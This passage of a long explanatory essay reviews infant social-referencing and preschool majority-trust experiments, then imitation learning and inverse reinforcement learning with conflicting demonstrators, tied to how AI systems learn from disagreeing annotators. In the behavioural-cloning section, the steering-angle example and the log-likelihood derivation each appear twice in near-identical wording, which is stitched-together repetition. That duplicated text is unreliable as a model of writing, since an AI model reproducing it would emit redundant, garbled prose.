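After seeing adults disagree about an object, toddlers divided their attention about equally between that object and the neutral one, and neither mixed condition differed reliably from 50%. They explored the object "more" only in comparison with the other group. Fang and Xiao also compared consistent with mixed reactions on which object toddlers looked at first and how often they switched, and found no statistically significant difference on either measure. With three independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 is about 14%.

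It is also unclear what the toddlers' looking means. Fang and Xiao predicted that toddlers would look more at an object that made adults sad, but they looked slightly less. A long look could show interest, wariness or puzzlement, whereas earlier researchers watched whether infants would touch a toy. Sadness is also an odd warning. Sorce and colleagues tested sad faces in the visual cliff experiment too, but Vaish and colleagues leave out that condition because it is unclear how an infant there should respond to a sad mother.

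Fang and Xiao compare their result to the wisdom of crowds, the finding that pooled judgments can be more accurate than individual ones. But their experiment can't show whether toddlers who see several reactions reach better conclusions, because neither object was really good or bad.

It does give a little evidence about how toddlers combine reactions. The next table shows what three possible rules predict when four adults split in different ways.

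| Rule | Three happy, one sad | Two happy, two sad | One happy, three sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Approach, as if all were happy | No preference | Avoid, as if all were sad |
| Average the reactions | Approach weakly | No preference | Avoid weakly |
| Count each sad reaction four times | Avoid weakly | Avoid | Avoid strongly |

Fang and Xiao tested only an even split, and toddlers showed no preference. This counts slightly against the last rule. But even when all four women were sad, the effect on looking time was only marginal, so the experiment could easily have missed the effect of two sad women. The other rules all predict the same result for an even split. To tell them apart, researchers would need to test three-to-one splits, which could also show whether toddlers side with a majority, as preschoolers often do.

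Outside the laboratory, an infant is more likely to see a parent and a stranger disagree than to see four strangers disagree. The studies that Ehli and colleagues review give some indirect evidence about whose reaction would matter more to the infant. In most of them, infants in an uncertain situation looked more at an unfamiliar experimenter than at their mothers. One explanation is that the experimenter seems to be the expert in a laboratory, but in one study infants also looked more at the experimenter at home.

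What infants did after looking varied much more. In some studies they explored more with the stranger, while in others they approached the object only after getting information from a parent or a more familiar experimenter. In one study they looked more at a toy when their mother gave the information but played with it more when the stranger did. Infants evidently distinguish between adults, whereas the Bradley–Terry model treats annotators as interchangeable, but the evidence does not support a simple ranking of whom infants trust.

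### Is the reaction about the toy or about the person?

An infant could take an adult's reaction as information about the object or about the adult. Gergely, Egyed and Király (2007) contrast these two interpretations in *On pedagogy*. On what they call the mindreading account, an infant who sees a woman grimace at a toy concludes that she dislikes it. Their own account, which they call pedagogy, holds that infants are ready to be taught. Eye contact, the sing-song voice that adults use with babies or the sound of the infant's own name signals that the adult is about to show them something worth knowing. An infant who gets such a signal takes the grimace to mean that the toy is bad.

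In a study of 14-month-olds, Gergely and colleagues contrasted two accounts of how infants interpret an adult's reaction to an object: as an attitude other people share, or as that adult's own. *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy* (Egyed, Király and Gergely, 2013) then showed that 18-month-olds can interpret a reaction either way. When an adult addressed the infants before reacting to an object, the infants expected other people to share the reaction. When the adult reacted without addressing them, they treated the reaction as only that adult's attitude.

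When adults disagree about an object, it matters whether their reactions are about the object or about the adults themselves. Suppose one adult smiles at a toy and another grimaces. If both reactions are about the toy, they contradict each other, and it makes sense for the infant to pool them or work out whom to trust. If they are about the adults, both can be right, and pooling them would lose the information about who likes what.

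The women in Fang and Xiao's videos all began with "Hi baby! Look here!" If Egyed and colleagues are right, toddlers should have taken the happy and sad reactions as conflicting information about the toy. Toddlers who overheard the same women talking to one another might have seen no conflict. Running the experiment both ways would test whether any disagreement makes toddlers curious, or only disagreement about something they take to be a fact.

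Infants sometimes tie a reaction they overhear to the person who had it. In *Emotional Eavesdropping* (Repacholi and Meltzoff, 2007), 18-month-olds watched an experimenter play with objects, for example by pressing a button with a stick to make a buzz. A second adult came in and angrily told the experimenter that this was aggravating. The experimenter replied in a neutral tone that she had found it interesting. When the infants then got the object, the anger affected what they did with it only if the second adult was still there and facing them.

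These infants had seen one adult do something calmly and another object to it, and they behaved according to who was watching. This is one way to handle disagreement, and it requires remembering which adult had which attitude. But their behavior does not prove that they thought the action was acceptable to everyone else. They may have learned that pressing the button was forbidden and noticed that nobody was around to enforce the ban.

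The evidence is mixed. In *Infants Generalize Emotional Dispositions Across People*, Ruba also had 15-month-olds watch one adult get angry at another over a series of objects. Although the anger was not directed at the infants, they treated other people as prone to anger too. Whether the emotion is positive or negative may also matter. In *Person-centred positive emotions, object-centred negative emotions*, Vaish, Grossmann and Woodward (2015) report that 2-year-olds generalise negative emotions from one person to others, but not positive ones.

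If younger infants do the same, this would help explain the negativity bias. The infant would take a smile to mean that this woman likes the toy, which is little reason for the infant to want it. The infant would take a grimace to mean that something is wrong with the toy, which is a reason for anyone to avoid it. An infant who saw both reactions could accept both without contradiction and still stay away from the toy. Infants would then give negative reactions more weight because of what they think each reaction is about, without needing a separate rule that bad news counts more.

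Whether an adult addresses the infant is also not a reliable sign of whether the reaction is just personal taste. A father who turns to his daughter, says her name and pulls a face at an olive is expressing his own taste as if he were teaching her, and she might conclude that olives are bad. A scream at a wasp contains information that applies to her too, even if she only overhears it.

Developers can make the distinction clearer for annotators than parents can for infants. They can ask "Which answer do you prefer?" when they want to know the annotator's own preference, and "Which answer would help this patient more?" when they want a judgment of the answer.

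### From avoiding a toy to learning a value

An infant who avoids a toy after an adult frowns might simply have caught the adult's mood rather than learned a value. Psychologists call this emotional contagion, and it doesn't require the infant to understand what the adult is upset about. Contagion would also make disagreement between adults much simpler for the infant, who would absorb some cheerfulness and some gloom without having to decide what either showed about the toy.

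More than mood is probably involved. Walle, Reschke and Knothe note in *Social Referencing* that infants on the visual cliff may smile even as they respond to a frightened mother by refusing to cross. The effect can also outlast the adult's expression. In a 2004 experiment, 14-month-olds touched a toy less an hour after seeing an adult react to it with disgust. Eleven-month-olds avoided the toy after three minutes but not after an hour. These infants had apparently learned something about the toy and remembered it.

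It is harder to rule out that infants look to adults for comfort in the first place. Ehli and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants looked at adults more after a toy dog barked than before. The bark made the situation more threatening and arguably less ambiguous, so infants who wanted information should have looked less. A frightened infant might look at two disagreeing adults just to find the more reassuring face.

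Even an infant who learns from an adult's reaction may be learning a fact rather than a value. An infant who sees its mother's fear at the edge of a drop can learn that going over is dangerous, which matters because the infant already dislikes falling. An adult's disgust at a harmless toy comes closer to passing on a value, since the toy has no bad consequences to learn about. But the infant might still think the toy is harmful, and its avoidance would look the same whether it had learned that belief or a value.

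The experiments therefore support only limited conclusions about value learning. By 12 months, infants can use an adult's reaction as evidence about an object, and those with enough experience can disregard that reaction when their own senses give a clear answer. By 18 months, they can treat the same emotional expression as general information or as one person's attitude. So a learner without language can do more than add up smiles and frowns. But the conflict experiments are not evidence that infants follow majorities, average people's reactions or keep track of two opposing sets of values.

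Even a firm finding about infants would not settle what another learner should do. The negativity bias suits an infant, who is small, mobile and surrounded by things that can hurt, and who loses little by leaving a toy alone. But if an AI system advising a patient treats every wince as a warning, it may say nothing useful, and the 55 observers who want frank figures would count that as a harm too.

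## When do children follow the majority, and when the better-informed person?

Experiments with preschoolers often have three people disagree with one, a design that would show how infants combine reactions. A 3-year-old can say which of two people to believe, so an experimenter can set a larger group against a smaller one and control what each group knows. Psychologists use the word "informants" for the people a child can learn from in these experiments.

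### Three adults against one

In *Going With the Flow* (2009), Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris showed 32 children aged 3 and 4 a film of four women sitting behind three unfamiliar objects, such as a paint roller and a knee pad. A voice asked the women to point to the "modi". Three women pointed to one object and the fourth to another. The child then had to say which object was the modi. Each child did this four times, with new objects and new made-up words.

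Three pointing hands might attract more attention than one. The researchers therefore showed 33 other children a film in which two women pointed at one object and a third woman pointed at another with both hands, so that each object had two hands pointing at it. The table shows how many times out of four the children chose the majority's object.

| | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Three women against one | 2.69 | 2.81 |
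| Two women against one, who points with both hands | 2.53 | 3.19 |

A child choosing at random among the three objects would score 1.33. But only about a quarter of the children picked the object that nobody had pointed to, so a fairer baseline is 2, the score for choosing at random between the two disputed objects. All four averages are still clearly above 2.

Then all but one member of the majority left, and she and the dissenter gave different names to some new objects. Children said which woman they would ask for a name, whose name they accepted and who was better at naming things. On average they favoured the woman from the majority on about 7 of 11 questions, where 5.5 would show no preference. They trusted the dissenter less, although nothing in the film showed that she had been wrong.

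Corriveau and colleagues could not tell whether the children thought the dissenter was less reliable or just liked her less. The difference matters to a learner who wants the truth, because a person's reliability is evidence of whether she is right, while her popularity alone is not.

### Counting people or counting observations

Kim and Spelke (2020), in *Learning from multiple informants*, tried to separate these explanations. They showed 4-year-olds a cartoon in which two talking circles looked into a box. One whispered to her two friends, and all three then said the box held a key. The other circle, who had no friends, said it held a brush. The children tended to side with the group. Another group of children saw the first circle say "key" three times while her friends stayed silent. These children showed no preference, so hearing a claim more often was not enough to persuade them.

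In a second experiment, the circle with friends never looked in the box, but announced that she would pretend to know what was in it and tell her friends. All three again gave the same answer, but the children now sided with the lone circle, who had looked. If they had been following the popular character, they would have sided with her again. Each condition had only 16 children, and the difference between three speakers and one repetitive speaker was significant only on a one-tailed test, though the second experiment gave a clearer result.

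The children's choice in the first cartoon is still odd, because one circle on each side had looked into the box and the two friends knew only what they had heard. Kim and Spelke suggest that the children took the friends' agreement as evidence that the witness was honest, since her friends would presumably know. The children may instead have counted three people and given too little thought to where the information came from.

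Buchsbaum, Gelpí and colleagues examined this more systematically with 157 preschoolers in *Can Children Balance Majority Size with Information Quality in Learning about Preferences?* An experimenter put out two closed boxes, each containing a toy or a snack. Four paper dolls looked into both boxes, one at a time, and all said the same box had the better item. Another four dolls preferred the other box, but only the first had looked. It whispered to the second doll, which adopted its opinion and whispered to the third, and so on. The child then chose a box and got what was inside.

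When four dolls had looked and four relied on hearsay, 73% of children's choices went to the box favoured by the dolls that had looked. In a second experiment, each doll in the hearsay group cited a different absent friend, and 65% of choices went to the dolls that had looked. In a third, all the dolls relied on hearsay, but three had each spoken to a different witness and the other three had spoken to the same one. Children chose the box backed by three witnesses 67% of the time. When the groups are equal in size, preschoolers take some account of both whether informants saw for themselves and whether they share a source.

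To work out what a sensible learner would do when the groups are unequal, Buchsbaum and colleagues built a mathematical model. The dolls are expressing preferences, so the learner has to allow for differences in taste. Suppose that a share λ of people prefer one of the two items, which we can call the popular item. A doll that has looked favours the popular item's box with probability λ. A doll that repeats what it heard adds nothing, because the learner already knows what the first doll thought. Let d be the number of dolls that looked and chose a particular box, minus the number that looked and chose the other. The chance that this box holds the popular item is

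p = λ^d / (λ^d + (1 − λ)^d)

The learner might not share the popular taste, so the chance that it picks this box is

λp + (1 − λ)(1 − p)

The children's choices in the first experiment fit a λ of 0.75. Four dolls had looked on one side and one on the other, so d is 3 and p is 96%. The learner picks the first-hand group's box 73% of the time. It never picks either box more than 75% of the time, because a quarter of people prefer the less popular item.

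A conformist learner uses the same formulas but treats every doll as if it had looked for itself. The next table compares the two kinds of learner, and an equal mixture of them, with what people did. The percentages are for choosing the box favoured by the dolls that had looked. The model's predictions use the children's λ.

| First-hand dolls against hearsay group | Learner counts observations | Learner counts dolls | Equal mixture | Children | Adults |
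|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | 73% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 83% |
| 3 against 5 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 83% |
| 4 against 6 | 73% | 30% | 52% | 42% | 83% |
| 1 against 7 | 50% | 25% | 38% | 36% | 57% |

Adults behaved much like the learner that counts observations, with a slightly higher λ of 0.84. They ignored the extra hearsay dolls and had no reliable preference when one doll on each side had looked. (The paper's abstract gives the number of adults as 301, but the experiment it describes accounts for 241.)

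Whenever the groups were unequal, children's choices fell between those of the two kinds of learner, and an equal mixture of the two fitted the choices better than either alone. Buchsbaum and colleagues conclude that children treat a majority as evidence in its own right, beyond what its members know. But when three dolls with first-hand knowledge faced five others, or four faced six, the children's choices did not differ reliably from chance. They clearly preferred the larger group only in the one-against-seven condition, where neither side had better evidence. So the larger group cancelled the advantage of first-hand knowledge, but there is no firm evidence that children preferred a larger group to a better-informed one.

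Most children kept track of the dolls. In a repeat of the four-against-six condition, 29 of 32 knew which group was bigger, and 25 of the 31 who answered knew which dolls had been whispering. The children still chose the first-hand group's box only 39% of the time.

An average near 50% across children could mean that every child was torn between the two groups, or that some children always counted observations and others always counted dolls. Each child chose twice. In the original four-against-six condition, 18 of 24 children sided with the same group both times, compared with the 12 expected if they chose at random. That hints at the second explanation, but the researchers did not find the pattern statistically significant.

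### When the majority shares a source

Other experiments suggest that children learn to discount agreement that comes from a shared source at around 6, or later if the task is harder. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* (Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Aboody and colleagues in which informants disagreed about which way a hamster had run. Six-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, were more inclined to believe a claim that went back to three witnesses than one that went back to a single witness.

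Younger children may even take copying as a sign that an answer is right. In a 2018 experiment by Shiri Einav, 8- and 9-year-olds preferred the answer of a group whose members had reached it separately, while 5-year-olds preferred the answer of a group whose members had looked at each other's responses first. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that the 5-year-olds may have thought that anyone worth copying must know the answer.

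Gelpí and colleagues ran their own experiments, with 492 participants in all, in which 4- and 5-year-olds had to work out which of two jars some toys had come from. A majority of informants always favoured one jar. Sometimes each member of the majority had drawn a toy independently, and sometimes they had all seen the same toy. This made no difference to how often children followed the majority.

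When the children saw the toys themselves, without anyone's testimony, their choices matched those of an ideal statistical learner, so they could reason about samples. They also gave too much weight to evidence they had drawn personally. Their difficulty seems to be working out what other people must have seen, which direct observation doesn't require.

In the boxes experiment, children preferred three separate witnesses to one, which seems to conflict with this result. But the two groups in that experiment were the same size and differed only in their number of witnesses, and the child watched the dolls meet those witnesses. When one side had a majority, children had a simpler cue to follow.

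Independence matters for any learner that judges a view by how many people hold it. The jury theorem, a classic result about when majorities are likely to be right, also assumes independence. Annotators who all follow the same developer's instructions are not fully independent, because their agreement may partly reflect what they were told to prefer.

### When the dissenter knows better

Children find it easier to reject a majority when one person obviously knows more than the others. Einav (2014), in *Does the Majority Always Know Best?*, had four puppets look at a drawing that 103 children aged 4 to 6 couldn't see. The drawing was ambiguous, such as a circle that might be a ball or an orange. Three puppets gave one answer and the fourth gave the other. For some children, the dissenting puppet had made the drawing. For the rest, the experimenter's brother had made it, and the puppet had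 only taken it out of an envelope from him.

Children sided with the majority on 2.98 of 4 drawings when the dissenter had only handled them, but on 1.00 of 4 when the dissenter was the artist. The 4-year-olds also trusted the artist, but they had no reliable preference for the majority when the dissenter had only handled the drawings, unlike the 3- and 4-year-olds who watched women point at objects. Einav suggests that very young children may need to see people agree, for example by pointing at the same thing together, rather than hear them speak one after another.

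The children also explained their choices. When the dissenter was not the artist, 80% of 6-year-olds mainly cited the size of the majority, about twice the share of younger children. When the artist dissented, half of the 6-year-olds mainly cited the fact that he had drawn the picture, but only 6% of 4-year-olds did. Most 4-year-olds evidently gave weight to the artist's knowledge before they could explain why.

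An artist is an unusual expert because he has some authority over the answer as well as better evidence about it. If he meant the circle to be an orange, it is an orange, no matter how many onlookers see a ball. A patient asking about a diagnosis has similar authority over whether they want to hear the survival figures. The 55 observers who favour frank figures may be right about most patients, but their view doesn't override this patient's own preference.

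Other kinds of expertise can outweigh a majority. In a Chinese sample, *Do preschoolers always trust the majority?* (2022) found that 5-year-olds trusted an expert over three people who disagreed. When the person was merely familiar, they trusted the majority instead. Three-year-olds showed no significant preference in either case.

A good track record is less persuasive to young children. Buchsbaum and colleagues describe an experiment in which 4-year-olds followed a majority with a history of mistakes instead of a dissenter with a history of correct answers. Six-year-olds followed the dissenter. In another experiment, 4-year-olds copied one person who succeeded at a task over a group who failed at it. Children probably find it easier to use success or failure at the current task than a record of past answers, which they have to remember and connect with a new question.

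### Who belongs to the majority

Children also respond to who the informants are. In *Children Trust a Consensus Composed of Outgroup Members*, Chen, Corriveau and Harris repeated the pointing experiment with 69 European American and 67 Taiwanese children aged 4 to 7. The women in the films were either European American or East Asian. Three women again disagreed with one, and then one member of the majority stayed behind with the dissenter.

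In the next table, the first number in each cell is how often, out of 4, children chose the majority's object. The second is how often, out of 8, they later favoured the remaining member of the majority. A second number of 4 would mean no preference.

| Women in the film | American children | Taiwanese children |
|---|---|---|
| All of the child's own race | 3.14, then 5.10 | 2.77, then 5.00 |
| Majority of another race, dissenter of the child's own | 2.58, then 4.47 | 2.25, then 3.54 |
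| All of another race | 2.07, then 4.45 | 2.86, then 4.57 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that children trust a majority whatever its race, but keep trusting a lone member of it only when all the women are of the children's own race. Both parts need some qualification. For the first, the researchers compared the children's choices with a chance level of 1.33, which counts the object that nobody had pointed to, but the children rarely chose that object. Against a baseline of 2, which leaves it out, neither American children who saw four East Asian women nor Taiwanese children who saw three European American women disagree with an East Asian one showed much preference for the majority.

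The evidence that trust disappeared is not strong either. When all the women were of another race, both groups of children still leaned slightly towards the woman from the majority, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment provides stronger evidence that race affected how much weight children gave to a majority.

Some preference for one's own group can make sense when learning words, because words mean what speakers of one's language use them to mean. Children may have used race as a clue to who spoke their language. But race would be a bad reason to trust someone about whether a toy works. So a learner that gives some people more weight may not be giving it to the people who know more.

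### Names, causes and tastes

"Yellow" refers to a particular colour because most English speakers use it that way, so someone who learns what most speakers call a thing has learned its name. Facts, such as how a toy works, don't depend on the majority in this way. If pulling a toy's ring plays a tune, it does so no matter how many people deny it, and pulling the toy's star might play one too.

*Children's Use of Majority Information Is Influenced by Pragmatic Inferences* (Pham and Buchsbaum, 2019) compared two kinds of learning in 250 children aged 4 and 5. Half of them learned which object was a "modi", and the others learned how to make a toy play music. Three women supported one answer, and a fourth supported the other, repeating it three times so that children heard both equally often. In the music task, children could see and hear that both methods worked.

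The researchers also varied what the women said about the answer they had not chosen. The table shows how often children followed the majority.

| What each woman conveyed about the other answer | Naming an object | Making music |
|---|---|---|
| She said it was wrong | 94% | 70% |
| She could see it but did not mention it | 65% | 59% |
| She said she did not know | 69% | 53% |
| She could not see it | 45% | 53% |

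Children followed the majority more often for names than for causes, although the overall difference was modest. Whether the women rejected each other's choices mattered more. When each woman could see only one of the objects, three could call one object a modi without contradicting a fourth who called another object a modi. The children showed no preference for the majority in that case, and 10 of the 30 answered at least once that both objects were modis. No child said this when the women had explicitly rejected each other's choices.

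Pham and Buchsbaum later pressed some of the children who had answered "both" to choose only one answer, and the children chose the majority's in 19 of 24 cases. One child explained that "more people said it". These children had already accepted that both answers could be right, and they used the majority to break the tie. If the experiment had allowed only one answer, they would have been counted as conformists.

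Some questions about values resemble questions about names, some resemble questions about causes, and some resemble neither. Some manners are conventions, which a majority can establish. Whether frank figures frighten patients is partly a factual question, so the better-informed person should count for more. Whether honesty matters more than comfort is not a question about what words mean, and an observer can't answer it by looking into a box.

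Even young children treat conventions differently from personal tastes. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello had 104 children aged three and a half help set up a tea party. The children chose the items they liked, and then an informant recommended others. The children gave up their own choices more often when the informant appealed to a convention than when the informant stated a personal preference. The experiment did not include a majority, so it does not show what children would do if several people's preferences conflicted.

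As with infants' negativity bias, a habit that suits a child may not suit another learner. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that overvaluing majorities may help children quickly learn their community's language and customs, and adults usually know more than children. They add that the same bias could help harmful customs survive. A learner that is not new to a community, or that helps shape what the community does next, might benefit less from the bias and cause more of the harm.

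The model that adults closely matched is a better guide to weighing testimony, but it has a limit when tastes are divided. Suppose λ is 0.55, as it would be if people's tastes in toys were split the way the 100 observers were between frank and gentle figures. If four dolls with first-hand knowledge favored one box and one favored the other, the learner would pick the majority's box only 51% of the time. However many more dolls looked, a learner choosing a toy for a particular child would still have at least a 45% chance of picking the wrong one.

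## What happens when a machine imitates people who act differently?

The preschoolers in these experiments heard what each informant thought and often knew how the informant had found out. A machine that learns by imitation usually has less information, because its record of what demonstrators did often omits their reasons and sometimes their names.

### Copying the average and copying the split

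Behavioural cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. A developer trains a network to output whatever action demonstrators took in the same situation. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset avoided an obstacle by steering 30 degrees left, and the other half steered 30 degrees right. If the network outputs a single angle a, and the developer trains it to minimise squared error, its average error is

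½(a + 30)² + ½(a − 30)² = a² + 900

Suppose half the drivers in a dataset steer 30 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and the other half steer 30 degrees right. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the mean of the demonstrated actions, because the mean always minimises that error. Here the mean is 0, so the car drives straight into the obstacle. If 55% of the drivers had gone left, the network would steer 3 degrees left and probably still crash.

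Averaging works well when people are all trying to do the same thing. If every driver had aimed for 30 degrees left and missed by a degree or two, the mean would be closer to 30 degrees than most of the attempts.

The network can instead output a probability p of going left, which the developer trains to make the drivers' actual choices as probable as possible. If a share q of them went left, the quantity to maximise is

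q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Suppose a fraction q of people go left and the rest go right, and a network trained to imitate them goes left with probability p. Training maximizes the average log-likelihood of the people's choices, q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). The slope of this function with respect to p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero when p = q, so a network trained on an even split goes left half the time and right half the time.

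This formula describes the drivers only through q, which would be one half if they had different tastes, if the left side was worse and half of them were too inexperienced to know it, or if they all panicked and swerved at random. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, add that demonstrators may have responded to something that wasn't recorded.

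A machine that imitates people can make many mistakes if its data leaves out the reasons they acted differently. Suppose doctors give frank survival figures to the 55% of patients who want them and gentler answers to the other 45%, and never misjudge what a patient wants. If the record leaves out what each patient wanted, a machine that copies the split will give frank figures to a random 55% of patients and choose the wrong answer 49.5% of the time.

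A machine that copies the split also has to stick to its choice. If it picked one of two sides at random at every step, the chance of picking the same side five times in a row would be 1 in 16. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, trained a simulated robot on about 10,000 routes from a planner that could see the whole map. Four existing learning methods succeeded in at most 43% of test cases with familiar numbers of obstacles, and at most 20% on new maps. Their own method first computed the gaps between obstacles, then chose one in light of its previous choice, and succeeded more than 95% of the time in both settings. However, it used geometry to list the options, and nobody can compute a similar list of the values people might hold.

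Machines don't always copy people accurately, either. Many robots now use diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action in small steps. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that ordinary diffusion policies suppress some of the ways people demonstrated of doing a task. A modified version made a real robot use its two hands equally often, but the robot's success rate at putting fruit on a plate fell from 75% to 60%. A developer who looked only at success rates would prefer the ordinary version, even though it left out some of what people did. Datres and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. If similar noise always leads to similar actions, a network that can produce both left and right actions must sometimes produce something in between.

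It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Datres and colleagues found few situations with several distinct actions in standard simulated robot benchmarks, and networks that output a single action remained competitive there. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) likewise concludes that capturing several ways of acting is not why diffusion and similar policies succeed on common benchmarks. Good scores on such benchmarks are therefore little evidence of how a method handles demonstrators who disagree.

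Developers of language models can also change the split after training by adjusting a setting called temperature. At temperature τ, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A 55–45 split becomes about 88–12 when τ is 0.1. *Transcendence* (2024) shows that a model cannot outperform its best expert by copying the experts' distribution exactly, but may do so at a low temperature, which acts like a majority vote. This helps when the experts make different mistakes, but when they have different tastes, it only removes the minority's choice. A developer may cause this unintentionally by lowering the temperature just to make the output more predictable.

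Some methods estimate how skilled each demonstrator is, but the demonstrations alone may not show which behaviour is skilled. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every demonstrator mixes one optimal way of acting with one inferior way. With six simulated demonstrators who acted optimally between 10% and 90% of the time, its algorithm estimated the proportions almost perfectly. But it could also reverse them and treat the worst demonstrator as the best, so an expert had to check at least one action. If the two ways of acting were passing on the left and passing on the right, the algorithm would still treat one as inferior, and the expert's preference would determine which.

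### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner tries to infer the reward function that a demonstrator seems to be pursuing, then pursues that reward itself. Knowing the goal is often more useful than copying actions when circumstances change. For example, a learner that knows drivers avoid puddles can steer around a puddle that none of the drivers encountered.

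Researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and the number of collisions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why this helps. If the learner's behaviour produces the same average features as the demonstrator's, it earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are. But many sets of weights can explain the same behaviour. For example, setting all the weights to zero is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

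Maximum-entropy IRL is a common way to choose among the candidates. In its simplest form, it assumes that the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its reward, and finds the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

An invented example shows what can happen when demonstrators have two different goals. Drivers can take one of three roads into town:

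| Road | Time saved | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 1 | 0 |
| Quiet road | 0 | 1 |
| Ring road | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Half the drivers care only about time and take the fast road, while the other half care only about safety and take the quiet road. If one reward has to explain everybody, the two features get the same weight, t, because the data are symmetrical. The fast and quiet roads then score t each and the ring road scores 1.2t, so the predicted chance of taking the fast road is

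1/(2 + exp(0.2t))

The chance is the same for the quiet road. Both chances rise towards one half as t falls, so the best fit makes t as negative as the software allows. The learner therefore concludes that drivers dislike both saving time and being safe, because a single driver with ordinary goals would sometimes take the ring road and nobody did.

The mistake doesn't show while the roads stay the same, because the learner uses the fast and quiet roads about equally, as the drivers did. But if a slow and dangerous road opens, with a score of 0 on both features, a learner with t = −10 will take it more than 99.9% of the time. A developer could forbid negative weights, but the best-fitting weights would then both be zero, as if drivers cared about neither feature.

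Pooling is safer when people want nearly the same thing. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each person's weights are a noisy version of a shared set. They prove that standard IRL methods, given enough people and long enough records, then do about as well as picking one person at random and acting as that person would. If the noise is small, this is close to the best possible result. They defend the assumption with the philosopher John Rawls's comparison of moral rules to grammar, in which people share the rules but sometimes slip when applying them.

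Even when people are like-minded, a learner may be unable to work out their values. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a case in which a third of people choose each of three actions. Two different sets of shared weights would produce exactly this split, but one makes the first action best and the other makes the second best. A learner could watch infinitely many people and still not know which set was right. They also warn that pooling people with widely divergent rewards may produce incoherent behaviour, as happened with the roads.

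### Sorting demonstrators by goal

A natural repair is to fit several rewards and work out which demonstration belongs to which. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, did this with a standard statistical method called expectation–maximisation:

1. Guess the weights for each of K possible goals.
2. Use these weights to estimate the probability that each demonstration came from each goal.
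3. Refit each goal's weights, counting every demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging to that goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 12 routes across a small grid with puddles. One simulated expert had avoided the puddles and another had ignored them. The researchers allowed for five goals, and the algorithm found two distinct ways of behaving plus three duplicates. In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in the style of four different drivers. A learner that had sorted these drives did better with a short recording of a new drive than one that had pooled them and one that had ignored them.

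The developer must first give the learner the relevant features, a model of how actions change the world, and a maximum number of goals. The method also assumes that each demonstration has a single goal from start to finish.

Later researchers relaxed some of these requirements. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) estimates the number of goals from the demonstrations. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) groups students by how they used a tutoring program, then allows for a person's goal to change partway through. A doctor, for example, might first comfort a patient and later focus on making sure the patient understands. Allowing for such changes improved predictions on student data and three sets of medical records.

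Sorting does not show which goals a machine should adopt. Two of the four driving styles involved hitting every other car, and the algorithm would represent these goals the same way it represents careful driving.

When the learner does not know whose goal applies, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues have it maximise the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging goals this way can find a reasonable compromise even where averaging steering angles causes a crash. For example, if the learner thinks a passenger is equally likely to care only about time or only about safety, the ring road averages 0.6 and the other two roads average 0.5. The learner therefore takes the ring road, which no demonstrator took but which suits either passenger fairly well.

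This result depends on both groups' rewards being on the same scale. If the weights for the safety-minded drivers were twice as large, the average would favor the quiet road. In this kind of IRL, people who act consistently get larger weights than people who sometimes stray, so their goals would count for more in the average, even though someone can take the same road every day without caring much about it.

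### Relying on a common task

People who act differently may still be trying to achieve the same thing. Tennis players all want to win, but some rush to the net and others wait for their opponent to make a mistake. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, gave each strategy its own reward, made of a shared part and a personal part:

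reward for strategy i = task reward + αᵢ × personal reward for strategy i

The number αᵢ sets how much the personal part of each strategy's reward matters. During training, a penalty keeps each strategy's total reward close to the shared task reward, so that the task reward captures whatever the strategies have in common. In simulations, the learned task reward correlated highly with the true one. A real robot also learned several styles of table tennis with this method.

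The method needs demonstrations that are already grouped by strategy. It also assumes that all the demonstrators have the same task, put it ahead of their personal style, and perform it nearly as well as possible. The method could suit doctors who all want a patient to understand the diagnosis but explain it differently. If some doctors wanted patients to know the truth and others wanted to shield them from it, the method would still produce a "task reward", and a developer could mistake a midpoint between two goals for something everybody wanted.

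*Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020) drops the assumption that the demonstrators share a task, but requires the learner to have a task of its own. The learner estimates the weights that define each demonstrator's goal and its own task. It then looks for the mixture of demonstrators whose combined weights are closest to its own, relying less on those whose goals are uncertain. Suppose the learner's task puts a weight of 0.8 on time and 0.2 on safety, and every driver's goal is known with certainty. The learner would take 80% of its borrowed examples from the fast drivers and 20% from the safety-minded ones.

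Conflict between the demonstrators does no harm here, because the learner only measures how useful each one is to its own task. But it needs examples labelled with rewards, from every demonstrator and from its own task. The researchers tested the method on minimising mathematical functions and running a simulated supply chain, where such rewards are available. A learner with no values of its own yet would have nothing to compare the demonstrators with.

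### Keeping every reward that fits

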